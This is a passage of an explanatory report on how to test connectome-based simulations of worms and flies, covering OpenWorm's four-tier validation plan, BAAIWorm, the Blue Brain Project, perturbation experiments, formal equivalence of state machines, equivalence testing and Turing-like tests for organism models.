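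An earlier project, Nemaload, had a similar aim. According to Asterisk, its founder, David Dalrymple, planned to perturb worm neurons with light thousands of times. He wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012. Haspel and colleagues argue that microscopes, neuron identification and automation are now good enough for such a project. They estimate that one automated setup could test about 50,000 worms a year.

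In their design, each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive protein, so a typical worm has about two neurons that respond to light. Different worms have different combinations of these neurons, and a simple flash of light is enough to stimulate them. The authors expect the combinations to cover all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

The chance that a worm has the protein in both members of a particular pair is 1 in 22,500, so 50,000 worms would include each pair only about twice. Randi and colleagues found that responses often vary between trials and worms, so two worms would not be enough to measure an interaction reliably. A particular group of three neurons would appear about once in 67 years. Running many setups in parallel would help with pairs, but much less with larger groups.

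### When single perturbations miss the interaction

Combinations of perturbations matter because their joint effect may not be the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a neuron fires if either of two inputs is active. Silencing either input alone changes nothing, but silencing both stops the neuron from firing. A researcher who silenced them only one at a time would conclude that neither was needed.

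Minnick and colleagues found a strong interaction of this kind in their simulated fly. A smell activated 68 percent of the Kenyon cells, neurons involved in learning about odours, far more than in a real fly. The researchers then silenced 11 types of excitatory neuron that contribute to this activity. Adding up the effects of silencing each type alone predicted that 40 percent of the Kenyon cells would stay active, but silencing all 11 types together left only 3 percent active.

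Testing every combination is impossible even in a worm. A single neuron with 20 inputs, each either on or off, has more than a million possible input combinations. *Discovering sparse control strategies in C. elegans* (2021) proposes keeping the perturbations small, so that only pairs need testing. Roughly, if each change has a strength of 0.1, effects that depend on two changes scale with 0.01 and those that depend on three scale with 0.001, which is usually too small to matter. But small perturbations don't show what happens when a circuit is pushed far from its normal state, as when a neuron dies.

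Models can also narrow the list of targets. Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a connectome-based model of antennal grooming that identified 10 neuron types, from hundreds of neurons, as likely to coordinate the movement. But experiments chosen using a model will tend not to test what the model leaves out, so some targets should be chosen at random.

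### Off-target effects and compensation

A perturbation may have effects the experimenter did not intend. Light can spill onto neighbouring neurons, and a genetic line meant to label one type of cell may label others. The animal may also see or feel the light. Such effects would undermine the effectome method, which assumes that the laser acts only through the chosen neurons. The standard control is to shine the same light on animals without the light-sensitive protein. Randi and colleagues ran this control for one neuron type, AVA, and found that worms with the protein reversed more often than ordinary worms under the same light.

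Light can also force neurons into unnatural activity, such as by making a whole group fire at once. Randi and colleagues chose light pulses that produced responses about as large as those to a smell. Experimenters can usually disturb only whole cells, whereas a modeller can delete a single connection. Kyllmann and Keesey describe manipulating individual synapses at scale in living animals as a goal not yet reached, so many of a model's most specific predictions have no matching experiment yet.

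A nervous system may also compensate for damage. If a worm loses a neuron as a larva and is tested as an adult, its remaining neurons have had days to adjust. The worm may then behave normally even though the neuron mattered before the operation. Most connectome-based models don't simulate this adjustment, so they could correctly predict the immediate effect of losing a neuron but fail to match the adult worm. Silencing neurons with light avoids much of this problem, because the experimenter can compare the same animal's behaviour seconds before, during and after the silencing.

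## How are tests of cells, circuits and whole animals combined?

Researchers can test a simulated worm against electrical recordings from single cells, activity across the brain, crawling movements and the effects of killing neurons. The results may disagree, because errors at one scale can cancel out or grow at the next. OpenWorm, an open-science project that has been building a digital worm since 2011, has published a detailed plan for combining all four kinds of test. Most of these tests do not run yet, and a central one compares two different quantities.

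### Passing at one scale and failing at another

Suppose the motor neurons in a simulated worm are twice as active as they should be and its muscles are half as strong. The two errors cancel, and the worm crawls normally. Correcting only the muscles then makes the crawling worse, although the model has become more accurate.

The model of the worm's premotor neurons that was compared with the stimulation atlas may be a real case. According to its preprint, *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), the model differs from some published predictions about which connections excite and which inhibit, but it still switches at random between behavioural states, as real worms do. The preprint concludes that this switching is very robust, so it is a poor test of whether the signs are right.

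Accurate parts can also add up to an inaccurate circuit. Suppose a neuron receives an input *I*, and its partners feed back a fraction *w* of its own activity *x*. The activity settles where *x* = *I* + *wx*, so:

$$x = \frac{I}{1 - w}$$

If the feedback strength *w* is 0.9, the loop amplifies the input 10-fold. If a model makes the feedback 5 percent too strong, *w* is 0.945 and the loop amplifies the input 18-fold. The feedback would pass a test that allowed errors of 5 percent, but the circuit's response would be 82 percent too large.

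### OpenWorm's four tiers

The plan, OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026), divides the tests into four tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 are meant to be blocking, which means that a proposed change to the model cannot join the main version if it fails them, unless the project's founder approves an exception. The table shows the plan as it stood in February 2026:

| Tier | Measure | Pass mark | Reason given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
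| 1: single cells | Voltage, currents and calcium in isolated neurons | Differs by property, such as resting voltage within 5 mV | Measurements are noisy and animals differ | Some scripts exist, but not automated |
| 2a: circuit | Correlations between all pairs of neurons | Correlation above 0.5 with data from real worms | Real recordings agree with each other at only 0.6 to 0.8 | Data available, test not automated |
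| 2b: neuropeptides | Change when neuropeptide release stops | Correlation above 0.3 with the change in mutant worms | The change is smaller and noisier than the original signal | Waiting for neuropeptides in the model |
| 3: movement | Speed, wavelength, frequency, amplitude and gait | Within 15 percent of the real average | Real worms vary by 15 to 25 percent | Blocked by broken analysis software |
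| 4: perturbations | Effects of removing neurons, channels or genes | Right direction in at least 70 percent of cases, size within 30 percent | Normal behaviour can have the wrong causes | Future work |

The plan is inconsistent about its progress. It lists seven test scripts as still to be created, including two for Tier 1, but its status note mentions existing Tier 1 scripts. Developers were running checks by hand before major releases. The Tier 3 software had not been updated since January 2020, and OpenWorm estimated that repairing it would take about 33 hours.

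### Single cells

Researchers have detailed recordings for only about 7 of the worm's roughly 120 neuron types. OpenWorm's limits for these may be too loose for a circuit to work. In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, for example, a neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. A resting voltage 5 millivolts too high, which Tier 1 would accept, would leave such a neuron only 2 millivolts short of firing.

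For the other types, OpenWorm plans to use CeNGEN, an atlas of which genes are active in each type of worm neuron. If a neuron strongly expresses the gene for one calcium channel but not the gene for one potassium channel, the simulated neuron should have a large current through the first and almost none through the second. Its currents should also rank in roughly the same order as the activity of the genes for their channels.

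This check can catch large mistakes, but it isn't an independent test, because OpenWorm uses the same gene data to set the current strengths. Agreement would mainly show that the conversion from gene data to current strengths worked. OpenWorm also acknowledges that gene activity is an imperfect guide to how much current a cell's channels carry.

### Did anyone image all 302 neurons?

In Tier 2a, the simulation runs for 60 seconds without a stimulus. A program calculates how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons correlates, then compares the resulting 302-by-302 table with one from real worms. OpenWorm's plain-language guide, *How We Know It's Working*, attributes the real table to Randi and colleagues. It describes their work as whole-brain imaging that shows these correlations for all 302 neurons.

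Both parts of that description are wrong. Randi and colleagues recorded only neurons in the head, and they measured 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the 90,902 possible among the worm's 302 neurons, counting each direction separately. In OpenWorm's own connectome toolbox, *PeptidergicHubs Randi2023 data* lists 181 of the 302 neurons as being in this dataset.

The more serious problem is that Tier 2a treats the atlas as a table of correlations, when it contains responses to stimulation. Even a perfect simulation could therefore fail the test. The toolbox's code, also from OpenWorm, correctly loads the atlas as a map of signal propagation. If neuron A excites neuron B and B does not affect A, the atlas has a large value from A to B and none from B to A, while the correlation between them is a single number. Two neurons that share an input can also be strongly correlated without affecting each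 other.

OpenWorm could fix the test by stimulating each simulated neuron in turn and comparing the responses with the atlas, as the premotor study did. Or it could compare the simulated correlations with recordings of unstimulated worms. Randi and colleagues made such recordings, using light about seven times as bright as in the main experiment because the worms showed very little spontaneous activity under the dimmer light.

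The pass mark of 0.5 also needs a better justification. OpenWorm cites Randi and colleagues for the range of 0.6 to 0.8 for agreement between real recordings, but the range does not appear in the main text of their paper. Even if it is correct, the best score for a noise-free model is the square root of the agreement between recordings, or 0.77 to 0.89. A model that scored 0.5 would account for only 31 to 42 percent of the explainable variance, which is too little to count as "approaching the reproducibility ceiling", as OpenWorm puts it.

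In Tier 2b, a more demanding proposed test, OpenWorm would run the model with and without neuropeptides and compare the change with the difference between normal worms and *unc-31* mutants. A model could match normal worms well and still get this difference wrong. But the mutation also disrupts the release of monoamines such as dopamine, so switching off only neuropeptides in the model would not reproduce the mutation's effects exactly.

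### Would a real worm pass the movement test?

OpenWorm bases the 15 percent margin in Tier 3 on the variation among healthy worms. It argues that a closer match would fit one animal instead of the population. The margin makes sense for four of the five measures, but the fifth, gait, is a category (crawling or swimming), so a percentage does not apply.

Many real worms would fail the test. Suppose each measure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percent of its mean. About 68 percent of worms would be within the margin on any one measure. If the four measures were independent, only 0.68⁴, or about 22 percent, would be within it on all four. Real measures are probably correlated, which would raise that figure, but nearly a third of the worms would fail even if the correlation were perfect.

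The 15 percent margin suits the average of many simulated worms better than it suits a single one, but it is generous even for an average. The reference data come from thousands of worms, so researchers know the real averages much more precisely than that, and noise would not explain a 15 percent error in a simulated average.

Tier 3 also includes rhythms that do not depend on crawling. The simulated worm should pump its throat three to four times a second and defecate about every 50 seconds. These rhythms are regular in real worms, so a large error would be easy to recognise.

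### Testing one simulation against another

OpenWorm's plan for Tier 4 includes a standard set of six perturbations. Three of the expected results, such as the loss of backward crawling after the AVA neurons die, come from experiments on real worms. The other three come mainly from BAAIWorm, another simulated worm. For one of these, the removal of all gap junctions, OpenWorm also cites data on mutants from Randi and colleagues, but the main text of their paper describes no such mutants.

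Agreement with another simulation is weak evidence that a model reproduces the real animal. It is especially weak between BAAIWorm and OpenWorm because BAAIWorm reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and body, so shared errors could make their results match.

The pass mark is also easy to reach. Five of the six expected results are that movement gets worse in some way, so always predicting this would get the direction right 83 percent of the time. The set needs more perturbations that leave behaviour unchanged. OpenWorm lists one elsewhere in the plan, in which worms keep pumping food after a laser has killed neurons in the throat.

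### Automated tests

OpenWorm borrows its approach from software development, where programmers rerun a set of tests whenever they change the code. For some tests it uses SciUnit, a framework that keeps tests separate from models. A SciUnit test contains an experimental measurement, a rule for scoring the model's result, and a list of things the model must be able to do, such as accept an injected current and return a voltage. Researchers can run the test on any model that does these things, so they can compare models built in very different ways.

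One common score is the number of standard deviations between the model and the average measurement:

$$z = \frac{\text{model value} - \text{average measurement}}{\text{standard deviation of the measurements}}$$

For example, if recordings of a neuron's resting voltage average −40 millivolts with a standard deviation of 5, a model at −48 millivolts has a *z* of −1.6. Using *z* puts voltages, times and distances on the same scale.

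Automated tests are good for finding which change broke a model, but less good for showing that the model is right. Developers who keep only the changes that pass are using the test data to select the model, so those data are no longer held out.

OpenWorm's procedure requires developers to write down a prediction and set the pass mark before they see the model's output, which guards against changing the pass mark later. But they then tune the model to match the reference data and report how well it matches those same data. OpenWorm also plans to use the movement measures from Tier 3 directly as training targets. A model could therefore pass Tiers 2 and 3 without predicting anything, so OpenWorm would also need to test it on data that developers never see during tuning.

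Some tests compare a simulation with another program rather than with an animal. In one test of the body's physics, developers predicted that an oscillation would last 0.36 milliseconds, found that it lasted 0.725 milliseconds in an older version of the program, and tuned the new version to match the older one. This is a sensible way to check new code, but it only shows that the two programs agree.

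### BAAIWorm: what was fitted and what was predicted

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, combines detailed neurons, a body and an environment in one simulation. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an announcement from the team's institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes it as a model of the entire 302-neuron nervous system. But Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons, as does OpenWorm, and list expansion to the full network as future work.

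The team divided each neuron into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and included 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of the simulated neurons against patch-clamp recordings and gave the others properties based on groups of neurons with similar functions. They also used recordings from single neurons to constrain the model, so a match with those recordings results at least partly from fitting.

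An algorithm adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in calcium recordings from real worms. It did not strictly follow the neurotransmitter each neuron releases, so some connections that excite in a real worm may inhibit in the model.

After fitting, the mean squared error between the model's correlations and the real ones was 0.076. Its square root, 0.28, is a sizeable typical error on a scale from −1 to 1. Whether this is a good result depends on how much the real correlations vary. The model would account for 62 percent of their variance if that variance were 0.2, but only 5 percent if it were 0.08. In the second case, predicting the average correlation for every pair would do almost as well.

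The simulated worm's body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra (small four-sided blocks) and 96 muscles. Simplified equations for thrust and drag let the simulation run at 30 frames a second. The concentration of food around the worm affects its neurons, the neurons drive the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration the worm senses. The simulated worm approaches food in a zigzag, much as real worms do.

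| Result | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|
| Electrical responses of five neurons | At least partly fitted |
| Properties of the other 131 neurons | Assumed from similar neurons |
| Correlations between neurons | Fitted |
| Zigzag towards food | Possibly a prediction, depending on how the team set the links between neurons and muscles |
| Effects of removing connections or neurites (the neurons' branches) | Predictions not yet tested in worms |

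The zigzag is the most interesting result because the fit to neural activity did not target it. But it tests the neural network only if nobody tuned the links to the muscles to produce it. If someone did, those links could account for most of the zigzag, as the trained decoder accounted for most of the behavior in the "digital sphinx". Running the same simulation with rewired connections would show how much the worm's wiring contributes.

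Zhao and colleagues also damaged the model. Removing the neurites made the body twist more and impaired forward crawling. Moving synapses to random places on the neurites made the head and tail swing faster but slowed the simulated worm down. Removing gap junctions disrupted the correlations more than removing chemical synapses did. Nobody made the same changes in real worms, so these experiments don't validate the model.

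Some of the changes would be impossible in a living animal, such as removing every neurite while keeping the cell bodies alive. The gap-junction prediction is easier to test, at least approximately, in mutants that lack gap-junction proteins. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) presents modWorm, a model of the worm's nervous system and body, and reports validating its predictions in living worms.

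### The Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, when the Swiss university EPFL and IBM agreed to use a supercomputer to simulate brain tissue. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung says the project had detailed models of neurons but no connectome showing how to join them, while researchers studying the worm had its connectome but lacked good models of its neurons.

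Henry Markram, the project's founder, and colleagues described a simulated piece of young rat cortex in the journal *Cell* in 2015. It contained about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, and most of its connections came from general rules. The team placed digital copies of neurons with 55 types of shape in a virtual block of tissue and found where their branches came close enough to connect. They then removed contacts until the number of synapses per connection and the density of contact sites matched measurements. They used the properties of synapses from similar pairs of cell types when nobody had recorded from a pair.

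The team then compared the circuit's activity with experiments on brain slices and living animals without retuning the parameters for each one. This is a stronger test than BAAIWorm's correlations, because the model was not fitted to these experiments. The measurements that guided the removal of contacts do not provide such a test, because the model was built to match them.

A later version covered several neighbouring regions with 4.2 million neurons. Cortex normally receives input from the rest of the brain, so the researchers added artificial background input and adjusted it to produce realistic firing rates. They then reproduced several experiments with one set of parameters. The model's responses to stimuli in those experiments are better evidence that it matches real cortex than its firing rates, which were fitted.

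Before these papers appeared, Seung argued that Blue Brain had a potentially fatal flaw, the "lack of a well-defined criterion for judging success". He wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. He also objected to the assumption that neurons connect at random wherever their branches meet. Researchers had already found exceptions, and a simulation with the wrong wiring will be wrong too.

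The comparisons made without retuning partly answer this criticism, because the model could have failed them. But a list of experiments that a model reproduces is a criterion for success only if someone decides in advance which experiments count and what result would be a failure. OpenWorm's pass marks have faults, but they are an attempt to do this.

### A worm that never existed

Tests at several scales usually use data from different animals. The original worm connectome was a composite of three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one male. Modellers then add electrical recordings from dissected worms, calcium recordings from immobilised worms and movement data from freely crawling worms. There may be no single worm that could match all these measurements.

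The genetically altered worms that supplied OpenWorm's Tier 2 data crawled at about a tenth of the 0.2 millimetres a second expected in Tier 3, so they would fail Tier 3. A model that reproduced their nervous systems perfectly might therefore fail too.

The result of a test can also depend on which laboratory's measurements are used. Randi and colleagues give an average speed of 0.15 millimetres a second for ordinary worms, which is 25 percent below OpenWorm's figure and outside OpenWorm's 15 percent margin. The two figures may not be quite comparable, because OpenWorm's covers only forward crawling. Any test of speed therefore has to use the same definition for the model and the animals, under the same conditions.

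Combining data is riskier in worms than in animals with larger brains. Seung points out that the worm's 300 or so neurons belong to about 100 types, so almost every left and right pair is its own type and may need its own model. In the cortex, thousands of similar neurons can share one model. Averaging does not solve the problem, because a model built from average values can behave unlike any of the animals measured.

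A better approach is to measure the same animals at more than one scale, for example by filming a worm's movement while recording its neurons. If that isn't possible, modellers can at least match the age, sex, strain and conditions of the animals in each test. Disagreements between results at different scales are then more likely to come from the model.

### Why a single total score can hide a failure

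It is tempting to combine all the tests into one number, so that models can be ranked. Suppose two models have these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Circuit | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Movement | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Perturbations | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Model A has the higher average, although it gets almost every perturbation wrong. A very low score lowers the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four scores) more than it lowers the average, so Model B has the higher geometric mean. A researcher who wants to predict a drug's effects can't tell from either number that only Model B is likely to be useful.

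Pooling the individual tests instead of the tiers would make pairs of neurons count for almost the whole score, because a brain recording supplies thousands of pairs, while OpenWorm measures crawling in five ways. Similarly, the 91 percent accuracy of Shiu and colleagues' fly model came mostly from one large experiment in which most cell types had no effect.

OpenWorm rejects a single score for these reasons and counts a model as validated only if it passes all four tiers. Its rules for accepting changes are weaker. Only a Tier 2 failure can block a change, because failures in Tiers 1 and 4 are allowed and Tier 3 cannot be run.

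Requiring a model to pass every test can also be too strict. If a perfect model had a 95 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would pass all 20 only 36 percent of the time. Testers need to either set margins that allow for the number of tests or decide in advance which failures matter for the model's purpose. Either way, they should publish the individual scores alongside the verdict.

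### Where coverage is thin

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features appeared in none of them. The ratings describe what the models represent rather than how accurate they are, but a low rating shows which tests would be pointless, such as testing long-term learning in a model whose connections cannot change.

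The report's descriptions of three worm models show how differently the gaps fall. The third is the set of networks that Simeon and colleagues trained to predict the next step of brain activity:

| | OpenWorm | BAAIWorm | Simeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Detailed, with many values inferred from other species | Detailed, five checked against recordings | Artificial units |
| Network activity | Compared with calcium recordings | Fitted to calcium recordings | Trained on recordings from 284 worms |
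| Body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feedback from body to neurons | Not yet | Yes | No |
| Behaviour | Basic crawling | Zigzag towards food | None |

OpenWorm's simulated neurons drive its body but get no sensory feedback from it, so the model can't yet be tested on behaviour that depends on what the worm senses. BAAIWorm has that feedback but has been tested on only one behaviour, whereas real worms also sleep, search for food in a set pattern and learn to avoid harmful smells.

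Neuropeptides are the clearest gap in worm simulations. The worm has more than 300 of them, and researchers have identified 461 pairings between neuropeptides and the receptors they activate. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that accounted for them. OpenWorm's Tier 2b would test this part of a model, but no model is ready for that test.

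## What would show that a model is behaviourally equivalent to the animal?

A model could pass all four of OpenWorm's tiers and still behave unlike a worm in a situation that none of them includes. Behavioural equivalence is the broader claim that the model and the animal agree, within a stated margin, on all responses across a stated range of situations. Computer scientists know how to establish exact equivalence between simple machines, and their results show how far testing can support a claim of behavioural equivalence.

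### When two machines are equivalent

A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of internal states. Each input moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and its output depends on its state. The table describes a toy worm that backs up after a touch on the head and crawls forwards after a touch on the tail, along with a model of it:

| Machine | State | Output | Next state after a head touch | Next state after a tail touch |
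|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy worm | F | Crawls forwards | B | F |
| Toy worm | B | Crawls backwards | B | F |
| Model | F₁ | Crawls forwards | B₁ | F₁ |
| Model | B₁ | Crawls backwards | B₂ | F₁ |
| Model | B₂ | Crawls backwards | B₁ | F₁ |

A lecture on state machines from MIT OpenCourseWare defines two machines as equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces identical outputs from both. If *A*(*w*) and *M*(*w*) are the outputs of the animal and the model after the sequence *w*, this means:

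$$A(w) = M(w) \quad \text{for every finite sequence } w$$

There are infinitely many sequences, so nobody can check them one at a time. Bisimulation is a way round this. It is a list *R* of pairs, each made up of one state from each machine. The two states in a pair must have the same output, and every move that one can make must have a counterpart in the other:

$$\text{if } (p,q) \in R \text{ and } p \xrightarrow{a} p', \text{ then } q \xrightarrow{a} q' \text{ for some } q' \text{ with } (p',q') \in R$$

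Here *a* is an input, and the same rule applies with *p* and *q* exchanged. If the two starting states form a pair in such a list, the machines always behave the same way when given the same inputs. For the toy worm and its model, the list is (F, F₁), (B, B₁) and (B, B₂). A head touch takes the first pair to the second, the second to the third and the third back to the second. A tail touch takes every pair to the first. The machines are therefore equivalent, although the model's state also depends on whether the number of head touches in a row is odd or even. Bisimulation is looser than Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation, which requires a one-to-one match between states.

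Two machines without randomness are bisimilar exactly when their outputs always agree. Machines with randomness can produce the same outputs with the same probabilities and still not be bisimilar. Suppose a flash of light makes a fly turn left half the time and right half the time. The fly picks a side as soon as it sees the flash, half a second before it turns, while a model of the fly picks only at the moment of turning. Both turn each way equally often and at the same time after a flash, but they are not bisimilar because no state of the model corresponds to a fly that has already picked left. A recording of the fly's brain during that half second could reveal the difference.

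### How many tests are enough?

Nobody has a list of an animal's internal states, so a tester can only supply inputs and watch outputs. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine unless something limits its number of states. Whatever the tester tries, some larger machine would have given the same outputs so far and would behave differently later. The MIT lecture describes a light with two buttons. After an hour of pressing, one button seems always to turn the light on and the other to turn it off. A different machine would behave the same way unless someone pressed the "on" button four times in a row.

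The problem is solvable if the number of states is limited. If two machines without randomness have *n* and *m* states and are not equivalent, some sequence of at most *n* + *m* − 2 inputs makes their outputs differ, assuming the tester also sees the output before the first input. The toy worm has two states and its model has three, so testing the eight possible sequences of three touches is enough to show whether they are equivalent. The tester has to return both machines to their starting states between sequences.

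Establishing whether two systems behave the same way can still take a very long time. For example, two devices might each have four buttons and a light. The first device's light never comes on, while the second's comes on only after one particular sequence of ten presses. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Trying them all from the starting state would take about four months at one press a second, and trying 10,000 of them would give only about a 1 percent chance of finding the right one.

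The second device needs 11 states to keep track of how much of the sequence it has received, and the first needs only one. A tester who knows these numbers can stop after trying every sequence of ten presses, because 1 + 11 − 2 is 10. If the second device might have 12 states, the sequence could be eleven presses long, and there are 4,194,304 sequences of that length.

The number of states a worm's nervous system can be in is also limited, but the limit is too large to be useful. If each of its 302 neurons could only be active or inactive, there would be 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Real neurons have graded activity and synapses that change, which makes the number of possible states even larger. Researchers also can't return a worm to its starting state after each test. They can use a different worm, but no two worms are quite the same.

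### A margin, a range and a time limit

Since exact equivalence is out of reach, a claim about an animal has to be approximate. It can take this form:

$$d\big(P_A(s),\, P_M(s)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ in } S, \text{ up to time } T$$

Animals vary, so *P*ₐ(*s*) and *P*ₘ(*s*) are the probability distributions of the behaviour that the animal and the model show in situation *s*. The distance between them is *d*, and the margin ε is the largest distance that counts as equivalent. The claim covers only behaviour up to time *T* in the situations in the set *S*.

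The margin for equivalence should depend on the model's purpose. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, calls a simulation adequate if using it in place of the real system gives nearly the same expected value. By that standard, a 10 percent error in crawling speed might not matter to someone studying how worms find food, but it could ruin a test of a drug that slows them by 5 percent.

The range can be very narrow. Mineault investigated a fly-brain demonstration that played one piece of music in Beat Saber and failed on others. That demonstration could support, at most, a claim about that one piece.

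Small differences can also compound from one comparison to the next. If a new worm model crawls 10 percent faster than an older one, and the older one crawls 10 percent faster than real worms, the new model is 21 percent too fast. To claim that a model is equivalent to the animal, a modeller therefore has to compare it with the animal directly.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks for evidence against that assumption. A small or careless experiment rarely produces such evidence, so worse experiments make it easier to report "no significant difference".

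Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the model's average μₘ differs from the animal's average μₐ by at least the margin, and the data have to show otherwise:

$$H_0: |\mu_M - \mu_A| \ge \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1: |\mu_M - \mu_A| < \varepsilon$$

The usual method is to calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the margin. (The interval is 90 percent because the method combines two tests, one at each end of the margin, and each has a 5 percent error rate.)

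Suppose the margin is 0.02 millimetres a second, or 10 percent of a real worm's average speed of 0.20, and speeds have a standard deviation of 0.04 among both real and simulated worms. Three experiments might turn out like this:

| Real worms, and as many simulated ones | Observed difference (mm/s) | 90 percent interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.030 | −0.017 to 0.077 | No significant difference | Fail |
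| 100 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.014 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Significant difference | Pass |

The first experiment found no significant difference, but its data are compatible with a simulated worm that is more than a third too fast. In the last experiment, the difference is almost certainly real but too small to matter.

A model could match the average speed of real worms without matching how much they vary or the order of their actions, so each response it is claimed to reproduce needs its own test.

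### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a tester draws situations at random from the range and the model passes in all of them. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

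If a model passes 300 independent tests in a row, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take three million consecutive passes.

The bound holds only for situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. If 3,000 random attempts on the second four-button device never turn on its light, the tester can correctly conclude that fewer than about one random attempt in a thousand will, but someone who knows the secret sequence can turn it on every time. Similarly, 300 passes on well-fed worms in the daytime don't show whether a model matches starved ones. The tests must also be independent, and 300 trials with one worm are not, because the worm may be unusual and its earlier trials affect its later ones.

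### A Turing test for organisms

Each of these tests checks only the responses that somebody thought to measure. Experts might notice other differences if they could choose their own questions. David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science, proposed a test based on this idea in 2005 and returned to it in *A Turing-like Test for Modelling Nature* (2013).

The test is based on Alan Turing's. Experts request experiments without knowing whether the results come from the real animal or a model, and the model passes if they can't tell which. The results have to arrive in the same format and after the same delay. Otherwise, the experts could identify the model, for example, if it finished a month-long experiment in an afternoon.

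Researchers must also be able to use the model to answer questions its builders did not expect. Harel (2005), in *On comprehensive and realistic modeling*, argues that a biological model should run like a computer program, on various inputs, one step at a time, and in best, worst and typical cases. A model that only reproduces a fixed set of published results could not be used this way.

R&D World's *Online Game Reveals Something Fishy about Mathematical Models* (2015) describes a simpler version with fish, an online game in which more than 1,700 players tried to tell real fish from simulated ones. The model matched the statistical properties of the real data, but both experts and members of the public could spot the simulated fish, so they were responding to a difference that the chosen statistics missed. Their success does not show whether that difference mattered biologically, because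 even unnaturally smooth movement could give a simulation away.

Sebastian Seung, writing in Scientific American, objects that a Turing test is useful only once a simulation is close to the real animal. Before then, modellers need to know whether their model is improving. If judges can tell two poor models from the animal every time, the test can't show which model is better. Measured differences in speed, timing or neural activity can show this, so a Turing-like test makes more sense as a late check than as a guide to development.

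### An adversary who looks for differences

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a stronger test. An adversary as capable as the modeller tries to distinguish the model from the real system from their inputs and outputs, while the modeller tries to fool the adversary. The adversary can learn where the model is weak, which a fixed set of tests does not allow.

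The obvious objection is that a capable enough adversary will always find a difference. A simulation has to simplify to run at a reasonable speed, and every simplification leaves some trace. The probabilities show how serious this is. If an adversary sees one record, which is equally likely to come from the animal or the model, the best possible chance of identifying it is:

$$\frac{1 + D}{2}$$

Here *D* is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the animal and the model give to any set of outcomes. Suppose a worm backs up after 50 percent of touches and the model after 52 percent. *D* is then 0.02, and the adversary is right only 51 percent of the time from a single touch. With 10,000 independent touches, the adversary can check whether the proportion is above or below 51 percent and will be right about 98 percent of the time, and with unlimited data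 it could detect any difference between the model and the animal.

The solution is to require the adversary to find a situation within the stated range where the model and the animal differ by more than the margin, rather than just tell them apart. The 2-point difference would then not count, however many touches it took to measure. Everyone also has to agree in advance how many experiments the adversary may run.

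An adversary can also miss a serious fault. Nobody is likely to find the ten-press sequence by watching the light, and an animal may have equally rare responses. An adversary with access to the model's code can run millions of simulated experiments, look for strange predictions and test only those on animals. That search would not reveal a response that the animal has and the model lacks, so some experiments should start from what biologists know about the animal.

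### Test batteries for emulated brains

Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests for emulations of individual human brains. One part compares network activity, including how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how strongly neurons' activity correlates, whether particular spike patterns recur, and how the network responds to stimuli. Some of these tests can catch errors in the software as well as in the biology. For example, time steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire in synchrony when they should not.

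The second part borrows from psychology:

| Ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Navigation | Finding the way through a maze |
| Dexterity | Placing pegs in a board |
| Short-term memory | Saying whether a letter matches the one several places back |
| Control of attention | Naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green |
| Flexibility | Sorting cards when the rule changes without warning |
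| Personal memory | Recalling events from the individual's own life |

The emulation should match the original person rather than score well, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Linssen and Koene also want each test to give consistent results when repeated, and tests of the same ability to give similar results. They expect personality and goals to change after an upload, so they suggest testing as soon as possible afterwards.

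Much of this could also apply to animals. A fly cannot name colours, but it can learn which of two smells comes with food, and a tester can compare the fly's mistakes with the model's. However, Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed battery of tests, some tests may overlap, and nobody knows which scores would be good enough. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

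Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads, and promised to share it in the "medium-term future". It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

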